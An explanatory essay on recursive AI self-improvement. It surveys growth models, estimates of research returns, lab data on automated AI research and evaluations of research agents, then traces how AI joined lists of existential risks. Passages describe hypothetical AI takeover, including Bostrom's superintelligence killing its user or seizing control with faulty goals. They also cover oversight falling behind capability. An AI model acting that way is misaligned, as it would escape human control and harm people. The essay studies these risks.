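Solomonoff's model meets both conditions, since its generation times of 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 4 years. But generation times can shrink towards zero while their total grows without limit. This happens if the first generation takes two years, the second one year, the third two-thirds of a year and the nth 2/n years. A million generations would then take about 29 years. If the nth generation instead takes 2/n² years, infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. Moravec had already found that computers would have to speed up in roughly this way for his own version of Solomonoff's model to reach infinity.

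The size of the gains hardly matters compared with how quickly the steps shorten. Ord imagines a loop in which each step multiplies capability by 2^A and the nth step takes 1/n units of time. Capability grows extremely fast, but there is no finite-time singularity. In another loop, the nth step adds only 1/n to capability but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, and capability reaches infinity in finite time. So a growth curve can become infinitely steep only if the steps become infinitely short.

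Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but if the model stays the same, these gains will soon run out. A better method of training a model takes months to develop, and a new technology for printing chips takes decades. AI may shorten all of these times, but each probably has a minimum. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies report their generation times, which outsiders could use alongside estimates of r.

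### Which quantity goes to infinity?

An infinity in a model can also come from the choice of measure. Suppose engineers track an AI system by the average time between its mistakes on one kind of task. As the system approaches perfect reliability, this average goes to infinity. If they track the percentage of correct answers instead, the same improvement appears as a rise to 100 per cent. The infinity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, and it may still be unable to do other kinds.

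The first mathematical description of a black hole similarly contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates, unlike the infinity at the centre. Ord thinks the same caution applies to METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. That measure could in principle become infinite when AI is perfectly reliable on the routine computer work in METR's tests, even if the AI still learned more slowly than a person or lacked creativity.

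Many changes of measure do not affect whether growth reaches a finite-time singularity. If a quantity goes to infinity on a given date, so does its logarithm. Whether growth is exponential depends much more on the measure, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows only linearly. Switching from Elo ratings to odds of winning can therefore turn linear progress in chess into exponential progress, but such a switch cannot create or remove a finite-time singularity.

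### An explosion that levels off

If the generation time has a minimum and capability has a ceiling, Ord expects something like the following sequence:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research. The generation time falls, the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. If each generation still improves by a constant percentage, growth is exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace.
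4. Capability approaches the ceiling and growth slows to a stop, so the whole curve turns out to be S-shaped.

An intelligence explosion could stop far below any limit on intelligence itself if it reached the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Explosions that started from different systems could end at different levels. Ord points out that people often assume the process would end in a perfectly rational superintelligence, which does not follow from the growth alone.

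Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds a ceiling to Jones's equation in another way, by assuming that r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.39, it drops below 1 after only 28 per cent of the doublings to the ceiling. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, although for some time they remain shorter than the first. Forethought concedes that this rule is a guess and that r could fall faster or more slowly. Even so, the rule shows why r at the start of an explosion is a weak predictor of how far the explosion would go.

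### Random discoveries and fixed delays

The equations so far give a single date for the infinity, as if discoveries arrived on schedule. Li and colleagues instead treat discoveries as arriving at random. In their model, the average wait for the next improvement gets shorter as capability rises, but individual waits vary. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor. Using the values from the worked example, they calculate the following dates for the infinity.

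| Size of each improvement | Average date | 5 to 95 per cent range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically none |
| 10 per cent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7 per cent |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14 per cent |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20 per cent |

In the model, chance affects only when an explosion happens. For any pattern of independent positive improvements, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and never happens otherwise. Lucky and unlucky waits mostly cancel out if progress consists of many small improvements, but if it consists of a few large ones, a single long wait near the beginning can delay the whole process. Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to real AI research, and what counts as one improvement is partly a matter of definition.

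As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty about its timing stays the same relative to the time remaining, even for an observer who knows r exactly. If each improvement doubles capability, the average time remaining is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needed twelve months to prepare and wanted a 95 per cent chance of being ready would have to begin while doublings still took at least 5.6 months on average. In the worked example they take 4.5 months at the start, so even a government that began then would have less than a 95 per cent chance.

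Uncertainty about r can lengthen the average wait more than bad luck can. If r is slightly above 1, growth runs away only after a very long wait, and these cases are enough to make the average wait infinite, even if growth is certain to run away eventually. For one published range of estimates of r, Li and colleagues find that the median wait is 17 months if r is above 1, but there is a 15 per cent chance that the wait is more than five years.

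They also confirm Ord's conclusion about time by a different route. Suppose an improvement helps with research only after a fixed delay of, say, three months, the time it takes to train and deploy a new model. Progress over the next three months then depends on existing AI, whose capability is finite. Capability is therefore still finite when those months end, and the same argument applies to the next three. However large r is, a fixed delay prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. This holds only if all the feedback passes through the delay. Training a model can take three months or more, but Chan and colleagues note that developers might get round this by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training.

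With a three-month delay and otherwise the same values, the equation used by Li and colleagues gives only about a tenfold rise by month 16.65, when the version without a delay reaches infinity. The delay prevents the growth from becoming infinite, but without a ceiling it would not make the growth manageable, because the growth still accelerates. In the long run, the number of doublings so far itself doubles every 6.4 months. A system that had become a thousand times as capable would be a million times as capable about six months later, and a trillion times as capable about six months after that.

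Li and colleagues also consider what happens if a company moves some of its AI researchers from building more capable systems to making them safe. Moving a constant share only postpones the infinity. Under the values in the worked example, moving half would delay it from about 17 months to 44. To prevent it, the share would have to keep rising with capability, reaching 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable. Raising the share in this way would bring growth back to exponential.

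Slower growth in capability doesn't guarantee that safety research keeps up. In one example, almost the whole AI workforce ends up working on oversight and growth doesn't run away to infinity, but oversight still falls further behind because ideas in that field get harder to find too quickly. If oversight research is that hard, money alone won't close the gap. The example depends on assumed values of λ and β for oversight, which nobody seems to have measured.

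### Feedback between industries

Growth may run away in several industries together even if it could not in any one of them alone. Suppose that one doubling of research effort brings 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance, so that both values of r are below 1. AI labour depends on software multiplied by hardware, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is more than the one doubling of research effort that started the process. In this simple case, growth runs away if the two values of r add up to more than 1.

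*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for runaway growth in a network of industries. Growth becomes super-exponential if technological and economic feedback are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. Technological feedback arises when research or automation in one sector makes research in another more productive, as between chips and software. Economic feedback arises when higher output pays for more research.

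A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress assumes that AI fully automates software research and that automation in other sectors reaches only 5 per cent. The model reaches a finite-time singularity within six years. Full automation of software research is a large assumption, but the result suggests that a software loop may need only modest help from the rest of the economy. Ord's objection applies if the singularity is taken literally, because every step in the loop would have to become infinitely short, including the construction of chip factories, which takes years. The simulation is better evidence that growth could accelerate a great deal than that it would reach any particular level in six years.

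*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar effect among organisations. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and shows that if companies share their improvements, the field as a whole can pass the threshold even though no single company does. A regulator who checked each company separately could therefore miss that the field had passed it. In this model, too, the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research is fast enough.

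Davidson and colleagues conclude that tasks which resist automation do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. When machines can't help with a tenth of the work, they can speed up the whole by at most tenfold, but this limit would rise as that share shrank. If the share halved every year, the limit would be twentyfold after one year and fortyfold after two. If the share never fell below 1 per cent, the limit would never exceed a hundredfold, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

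## What does the evidence on automated AI research show?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. The share is rising quickly. But whether this leads to runaway growth depends on how much it speeds up the research, which neither company's headline figure measures.

### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI tracks how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, finish the research tasks that staff give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures for longer tasks and for two kinds of work.

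| Work given to agents | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | March | 23 per cent |
| Tasks of two to four hours | October | 46 per cent |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | March | 13 per cent |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | October | 35 per cent |
| Watching training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79 per cent |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 1 August to 18 October | 25 per cent |

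These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. If staff gave agents equal amounts of the last two kinds of work, agents would finish 52 per cent of it without help at the rates in the table. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the work, the figure would rise to about 66 per cent even if the agents hadn't improved. The percentages can also understate improvement, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

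Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much of AI research and development AI performs, starting from the company's work as a whole instead of from what people delegate. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Its AI model, Claude, then investigated how staff do each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous).

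In August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, meaning that it did most of the task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. About half a year earlier, it had led 1 per cent or less. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The jump from 1 to 26 per cent is probably less abrupt than it sounds. Because the scale has steps, many tasks can cross the same threshold within a few months even if Claude's contribution to each grows only modestly. Claude also rated its own contribution, so the index would be inflated if it overestimated its role.

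### Automation is not the same as speed

If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the same research would take 74 per cent of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people handed over the least important tasks first.

Usage figures are no easier to interpret. According to the first report in OpenAI's series, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. That total includes time agents spent on dead ends. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human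 intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

A survey question in the November report comes closest to measuring the agents' value. The median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to keep their agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so agents add the equivalent of about two-thirds to the research workforce. That gain is substantial, but far smaller than the millions of extra researchers in some forecasts.

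People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues at METR in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about their effect in 2026, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

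### Estimates of r

Even an exact measure of today's speed-up would not be enough to predict whether growth will run away, because that also depends on r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers estimate r from the history of fields where people did the research.

Epoch AI has its best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure each improvement in Elo points. Epoch converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests the developers ran as a measure of research effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95 per cent range of about 0.54 to 1.12 includes the threshold of 1.

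For four other kinds of software, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and it measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. It started with a wide range of plausible values for r and used this single observation to narrow the range. The median value of r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically significant.

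| What was studied | r | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Includes much research that is unlike software |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Chess programs may not resemble AI research |
| Computer vision | Median above 1 | Measures the efficiency of training, not of running the software |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Median above 1 | Measures how much experience a system needs |
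| Programs for logic problems (SAT solvers) | Median above 1 | One data point |
| Linear programming | Median above 1 | One data point |

The third and fourth rows matter because, in the basic model, AI labour grows when each AI researcher becomes cheaper to *run*. A method that halves the cost of training an AI doesn't necessarily do that.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed such estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the feedback from better AI could outweigh the growing difficulty of research, even without additional chips. Forethought's model of the speed and size of such an explosion uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. It gives roughly a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance for more than ten years. The data justify a range of r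 this wide, so the result depends heavily on judgement.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that historical data can't settle whether a software intelligence explosion would happen. One reason is that companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. Suppose the efficiency of some software doubled ten times while research effort doubled eight times. Dividing ten by eight gives an r of 1.25, which implies an explosion. But if half of the efficiency doublings happened only because researchers had more computing power for experiments, the researchers' own contribution gives an r of about 0.63, which implies a slowdown.

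An experiment could separate the two causes by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their results. AI companies could do this more easily than anyone else, though it would mean limiting some of their researchers' computing power.

### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this using AI companies' spending. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

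A standard formula combines computing power C and research labour L into a total research input R:

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity, σ (sigma), is 1/(1 − ρ). The halves in the formula mean that chips and people matter equally at the start. The next table shows what the formula implies if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, as might happen soon after AI can do all the research.

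| σ | Increase in research input |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330-fold |
| 1 | About 32-fold |
| 0.5 | Just under twofold |
| 0 | None |

If σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research input only up to a limit. At a σ of 0.5, even a billion times as many researchers could at most double research input. A software-only explosion would then stall unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

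Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company should buy more of it per researcher. If the relative price halves and computing per researcher doubles, σ is 1. If computing per researcher instead rises sixfold, σ is about 2.6.

Their first specification counts all the computing power available for research. Companies bought far more of it per researcher as it got cheaper, and σ came out at 2.58, so computing power and researchers are good substitutes. The second specification counts *frontier experiments*, which are experiments on models close in size to the largest of the time. The largest models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. The number of frontier experiments per researcher hardly responded to the higher price, and σ came out at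 about zero.

The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about what counts as a useful experiment. The first specification is closer to the truth if ideas that work on small models also work on large ones, because a clever researcher can then learn a lot from small tests. The second is closer if many ideas succeed or fail only at full size. Most researchers would probably say both kinds of idea exist, but nobody has good data on the proportions. The sample also includes only four companies, which may have bought chips for reasons unrelated to the price, such as a growing belief that larger models would work better.

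Eth and Davidson thought AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips, for instance by using smaller experiments to improve algorithms. Epoch AI was more doubtful because hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which suggests new software ideas often need better hardware.

OpenAI's experience fits the view that chips are scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the allocation of chips to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59 per cent within a week. About 85 per cent of the freed chips went to other models. OpenAI expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks ease. In the survey, the median researcher valued 30 per cent of the team's computing power about as highly as 40 per cent of its people. This evidence doesn't establish a value for σ, but it makes a very high one less plausible.

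### When agents tried open-ended research

Most tests of AI research ability use tasks that a computer can score, such as making a small model train faster. Agents now beat human experts at several of these tasks. To see how agents do without automatic scoring, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* An agent works on the main question of a paper that is not yet public, and that paper's human authors review the result as they would a conference submission.

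They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training examples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, separate credit for experiments, and web access. It could start helper agents and have several AI tools review its drafts.

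The authors rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. Yet the agents had handled all the engineering, and they also reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken machines. Of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas.

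The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial data sets and gave up on them too soon. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals, found that they did not work and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal existed. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

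Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software tools. That agent made better use of real data, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same weaknesses.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed. The core team disclosed that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could lower a score by a point or so, but they are less likely to explain a strong reject, and the agents' own AI reviews never recommended acceptance.

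The bigger limitations are the models tested and the choice of task. More capable models have come out since, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest one even then. It is also unclear whether AI companies need this kind of research. If they can make most of their progress by raising scores that computers can check, agents with poor judgement could still speed up that progress a lot.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, doubt that such progress would lead to an explosion, though they expect rapid gains in areas like efficiency. They add that some bottlenecks become visible only when others disappear. For example, few people worried about the electricity supply for data centres until companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. This is a fair warning against assuming that all the obstacles are known, but it is hard to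 test because an undiscovered bottleneck is compatible with any amount of progress so far.

### The case for taking an explosion seriously

In September, Chan and colleagues made the most prominent statement of the opposite concern. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

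The argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the fact that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Because software can be copied, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level, and these could then build better and cheaper successors. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. The paper treats this as a serious possibility, not a forecast. It says that limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and long training runs could prevent it.

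Chan and colleagues rely partly on the company figures, citing Anthropic's 26 per cent and saying that OpenAI's systems routinely complete tasks that would take staff days. The claim about OpenAI seems a little strong, because in October its agents finished only 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, although they finished more when people stepped in.

The claim about millions of researchers also covers only labour, which is one of several inputs. If σ is near zero, a shortage of chips would leave most of those researchers idle, but if it is near 2.6, they would make an enormous difference. The paper's practical advice is sound in either case because it consists of gathering information and preparing before the answer is known. The paper recommends that governments place auditors inside AI companies and require regular reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress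 and the use of research budgets. It also recommends that they develop ways to slow an explosion in advance, since "the window for action may close" once one begins.

Pachocki and Clark can see data that outsiders can't, which gives their concern some weight. But they work for companies whose value depends on people believing that AI will become extremely powerful. Hinton and Bengio have less to gain, but they don't have access to that data.

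### Why researchers still disagree

Interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 found a similar divide between companies and universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers largely agreed that AI would progress from assistant to independent developer, and that self-improvement was possible. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

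Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at AI research for their own use. If they are right, tests of public models will lag behind progress inside the companies, so the companies' own reports will matter more.

*When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares two interpretations of today's use of AI in research. Some observers see it as the beginning of the loop that Good described, while others see an ordinary improvement in tools, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets. CSET concludes that new data may not settle the dispute, because people with different assumptions can interpret the same data as supporting either view.

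Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would take the rise in Anthropic's figure from 1 to 26 per cent in half a year to mean that AI is taking over its own development. A sceptic can answer that compilers automated nearly all the work of writing machine code, and programmers moved on to other problems. Both could repeat these arguments if the figure reached 80 per cent. A measurement could prove one of them wrong only if they disagreed about something more specific, such as how fast capability improves on a fixed number of chips.

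### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Some forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates much earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario "AI 2027", updated its forecasts on 10 November in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They now see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

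These forecasters read the same company reports and one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project's main reason was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That speedup is the right thing to measure, but the public figures are not enough to determine its size. Superintelligence on Chalmers's scale also requires more than beating top experts, and a forecast that AI will replace researchers in 2027 doesn't imply any particular rate of progress in 2028.

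### Telling an explosion from a steady trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately trained models in both fields, which is easy because computers can check the answers. Epoch did not see the same acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data sets, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

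In an explosion driven by feedback, the doubling time of AI capabilities would keep falling. If a new training method cuts the doubling time of some capability from eight months to four, and it then stays at four, progress is faster but the trend is steady again. Two or three successively shorter doublings would be suggestive, but their cause would also matter, because a company that triples its spending on chips can expect faster progress without any help from automated researchers.

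The most informative thing to measure would therefore be how fast software improves on a fixed amount of computing power. If each doubling of efficiency came sooner than the last while chips and human staff stayed roughly constant, that would be strong evidence that r was above 1. If AI came to lead 80 or 90 per cent of the research and doublings still took as long as before, the sceptics would seem right to compare AI with better tools, at least for now.

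Shrinking generation times would be another sign, and outsiders can partly track them from release dates. It would also matter whether the acceleration spread to work that computers can't check. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with each new model, which would be one way to find out.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from METR, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure reliably. A test that models nearly always pass can't measure further progress, and a test long enough to challenge them takes the skilled people used for comparison days or weeks to complete. A new model may be released before evaluators finish building such a test.

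## How did the singularity come to be listed with climate change and war?

It is unsettled whether AI research will accelerate out of control, but AI is already on most well-known lists of global dangers. In 2026, two large international surveys listed it with climate change and war, as did the statement that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. None of the three uses the term "the singularity". Over about 25 years, a small group of writers, several of them enthusiastic about the singularity, got it listed as a danger and changed its name in the process.

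### Leslie's catalogue

Nuclear weapons made human extinction a practical concern. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and in 1947 a magazine founded by atomic scientists first printed the Doomsday Clock. For decades, writers mostly dealt with one danger at a time. Good and Vinge warned that superhuman machines might exterminate people, but neither ranked that danger against others.

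*The End of the World* (1996), by the Canadian philosopher John Leslie, was one of the first books to put many possible causes of extinction side by side. Leslie began with familiar dangers, such as nuclear and biological war, the greenhouse effect and disease, then turned to neglected ones, including asteroids, nanotechnology, physics experiments that go wrong and a general unwillingness to have children. A separate entry on computers covered a nuclear war started by a machine, the breakdown of a network that people could no longer live without, and the replacement of humanity by intelligent machines. Moravec had predicted such a replacement in the 1980s and welcomed it.

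Leslie also had a general reason for pessimism, the "doomsday argument", which is unrelated to von Foerster's equation. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that you are roughly the 100-billionth. A person picked at random is a thousand times as likely to have exactly your place if the total is 200 billion as if it is 200 trillion. If you first thought the two totals equally likely, you should now think the smaller one a thousand times as likely as the larger. The argument uses only birth order, so it can't be used to work out which danger will end the human race.

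### Joy and the hotel bar

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these worries to a much larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine. He wrote that his unease began in autumn 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a technology conference. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots, which he had meant as good news, alarmed Joy.

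Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations, so few organisations can build them. Joy feared that the newer technologies might need little more than knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He also feared that their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. He concluded that people should give up some lines of research.

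Joy's argument depends more on replication than on intelligence. A stupid machine that copied itself without limit would worry him as much as a brilliant one, and neither would require an intelligence explosion. His essay did more to make Kurzweil's future sound dangerous than to explain why superintelligence in particular would be dangerous.

### Bostrom's definition

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the term "existential risk". He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes using technology to enhance human beings. He told readers of the Foresight Institute's website, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, that his new paper was a "beefed-up version" of a talk at one of the institute's gatherings. The institute promoted nanotechnology, so the first audience for the concept of existential risk was largely people who looked forward to the technologies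 in question.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal. It threatens to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to do lasting and drastic damage to what that life could become.

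This definition excludes moderate global warming, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a ten-year Nazi-style empire. Bostrom classed these as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable. He also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

He divided existential disasters into four classes:

- *Bangs* are sudden disasters that cause extinction.
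- In a *crunch*, people survive but never reach "posthumanity", a future in which technology has greatly extended human abilities.
- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

Bostrom placed the eleven bangs in rough order of probability, as a basis for discussion, and "badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth. It comes after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. Runaway global warming is last because Bostrom hoped that technology could counteract it in time. The case for the AI entry takes up three sentences and a pointer to further reading. It describes a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem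 and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Superintelligence also appears among Bostrom's shrieks. A superintelligence with faulty goals might take over and carry them out without killing everyone. A small group in control of the first superintelligence might impose its values on the world. Or a person whose mind had been copied into a computer might use the copy's growing intelligence to make it still more intelligent, leaving everyone else behind. This last scenario is an intelligence explosion, though Bostrom called it a "take-over by a transcending upload".

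In the same paper, Bostrom also argued that getting superintelligence early was desirable, because it could advise on policy and speed up the development of defences against nanotechnology, and because its own dangers would have to be faced eventually anyway. His definition of existential risk even counts the absence of a technological transformation as a disaster. If the transition to posthumanity proved too difficult for people ever to achieve, that would be a crunch of the kind he named "technological arrest". Few of the officials who now use the term "existential risk" would count a permanently human future as one.

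Bostrom thanked both Leslie and Joy for their help but disagreed with each of them. He thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory, but that some of the conditions for applying it to humanity were not met. Joy had proposed giving up research. Bostrom replied that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology, and that with self-replicating machines a single breach could be fatal. He preferred "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

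### A field forms

Bloom, Pace and colleagues write in *Existential risk* that Bostrom's paper introduced the term and that he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study such risks. Bostrom had complained in his paper that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks.

The subject became more respectable when Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, took it up in *Our Final Century* (2003). Rees discussed superhuman machines but worried more about biology, especially what a single malicious or careless person could do with it. The review *Extinction of the human species* also cites his concerns that new science could cause accidental disasters and that technology could speed up environmental damage until the planet becomes uninhabitable. Rees had no stake in transhumanism, so his interest showed that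 the subject could appeal to people who did not share its founders' hopes.

He also wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a volume edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Specialists wrote its chapters on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI, in which he called AI both a positive and a negative factor in global risk. The editors set a much lower threshold than Bostrom had in 2002, counting a disaster that killed 10 million people as a global catastrophe, but not one that killed 10,000. This let climate scientists and arms-control experts contribute without having to argue that their subject could end the human race. It also put AI in the same book as hazards with a long record of observation.

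In 2012 Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He judges "unaligned artificial intelligence" to be the most probable cause of one in the next hundred years, well ahead of nuclear war and climate change. AI had ranked fourth on Bostrom's tentative list less than two decades earlier, and it now ranked first on the best-known list in the field.

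The issue entered politics in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement did not mention climate change. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who run three of the leading AI companies.

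### From "singularity" to "loss of control"

By then hardly anyone who wrote about the danger called it the singularity, though people who wrote about the hope still used the word. Even the Singularity Institute had sold its name and its annual conference to Singularity University, and it took a new name in 2013. Altman signed the statement about extinction in 2023, and two years later he used "singularity" to describe a future of abundance.

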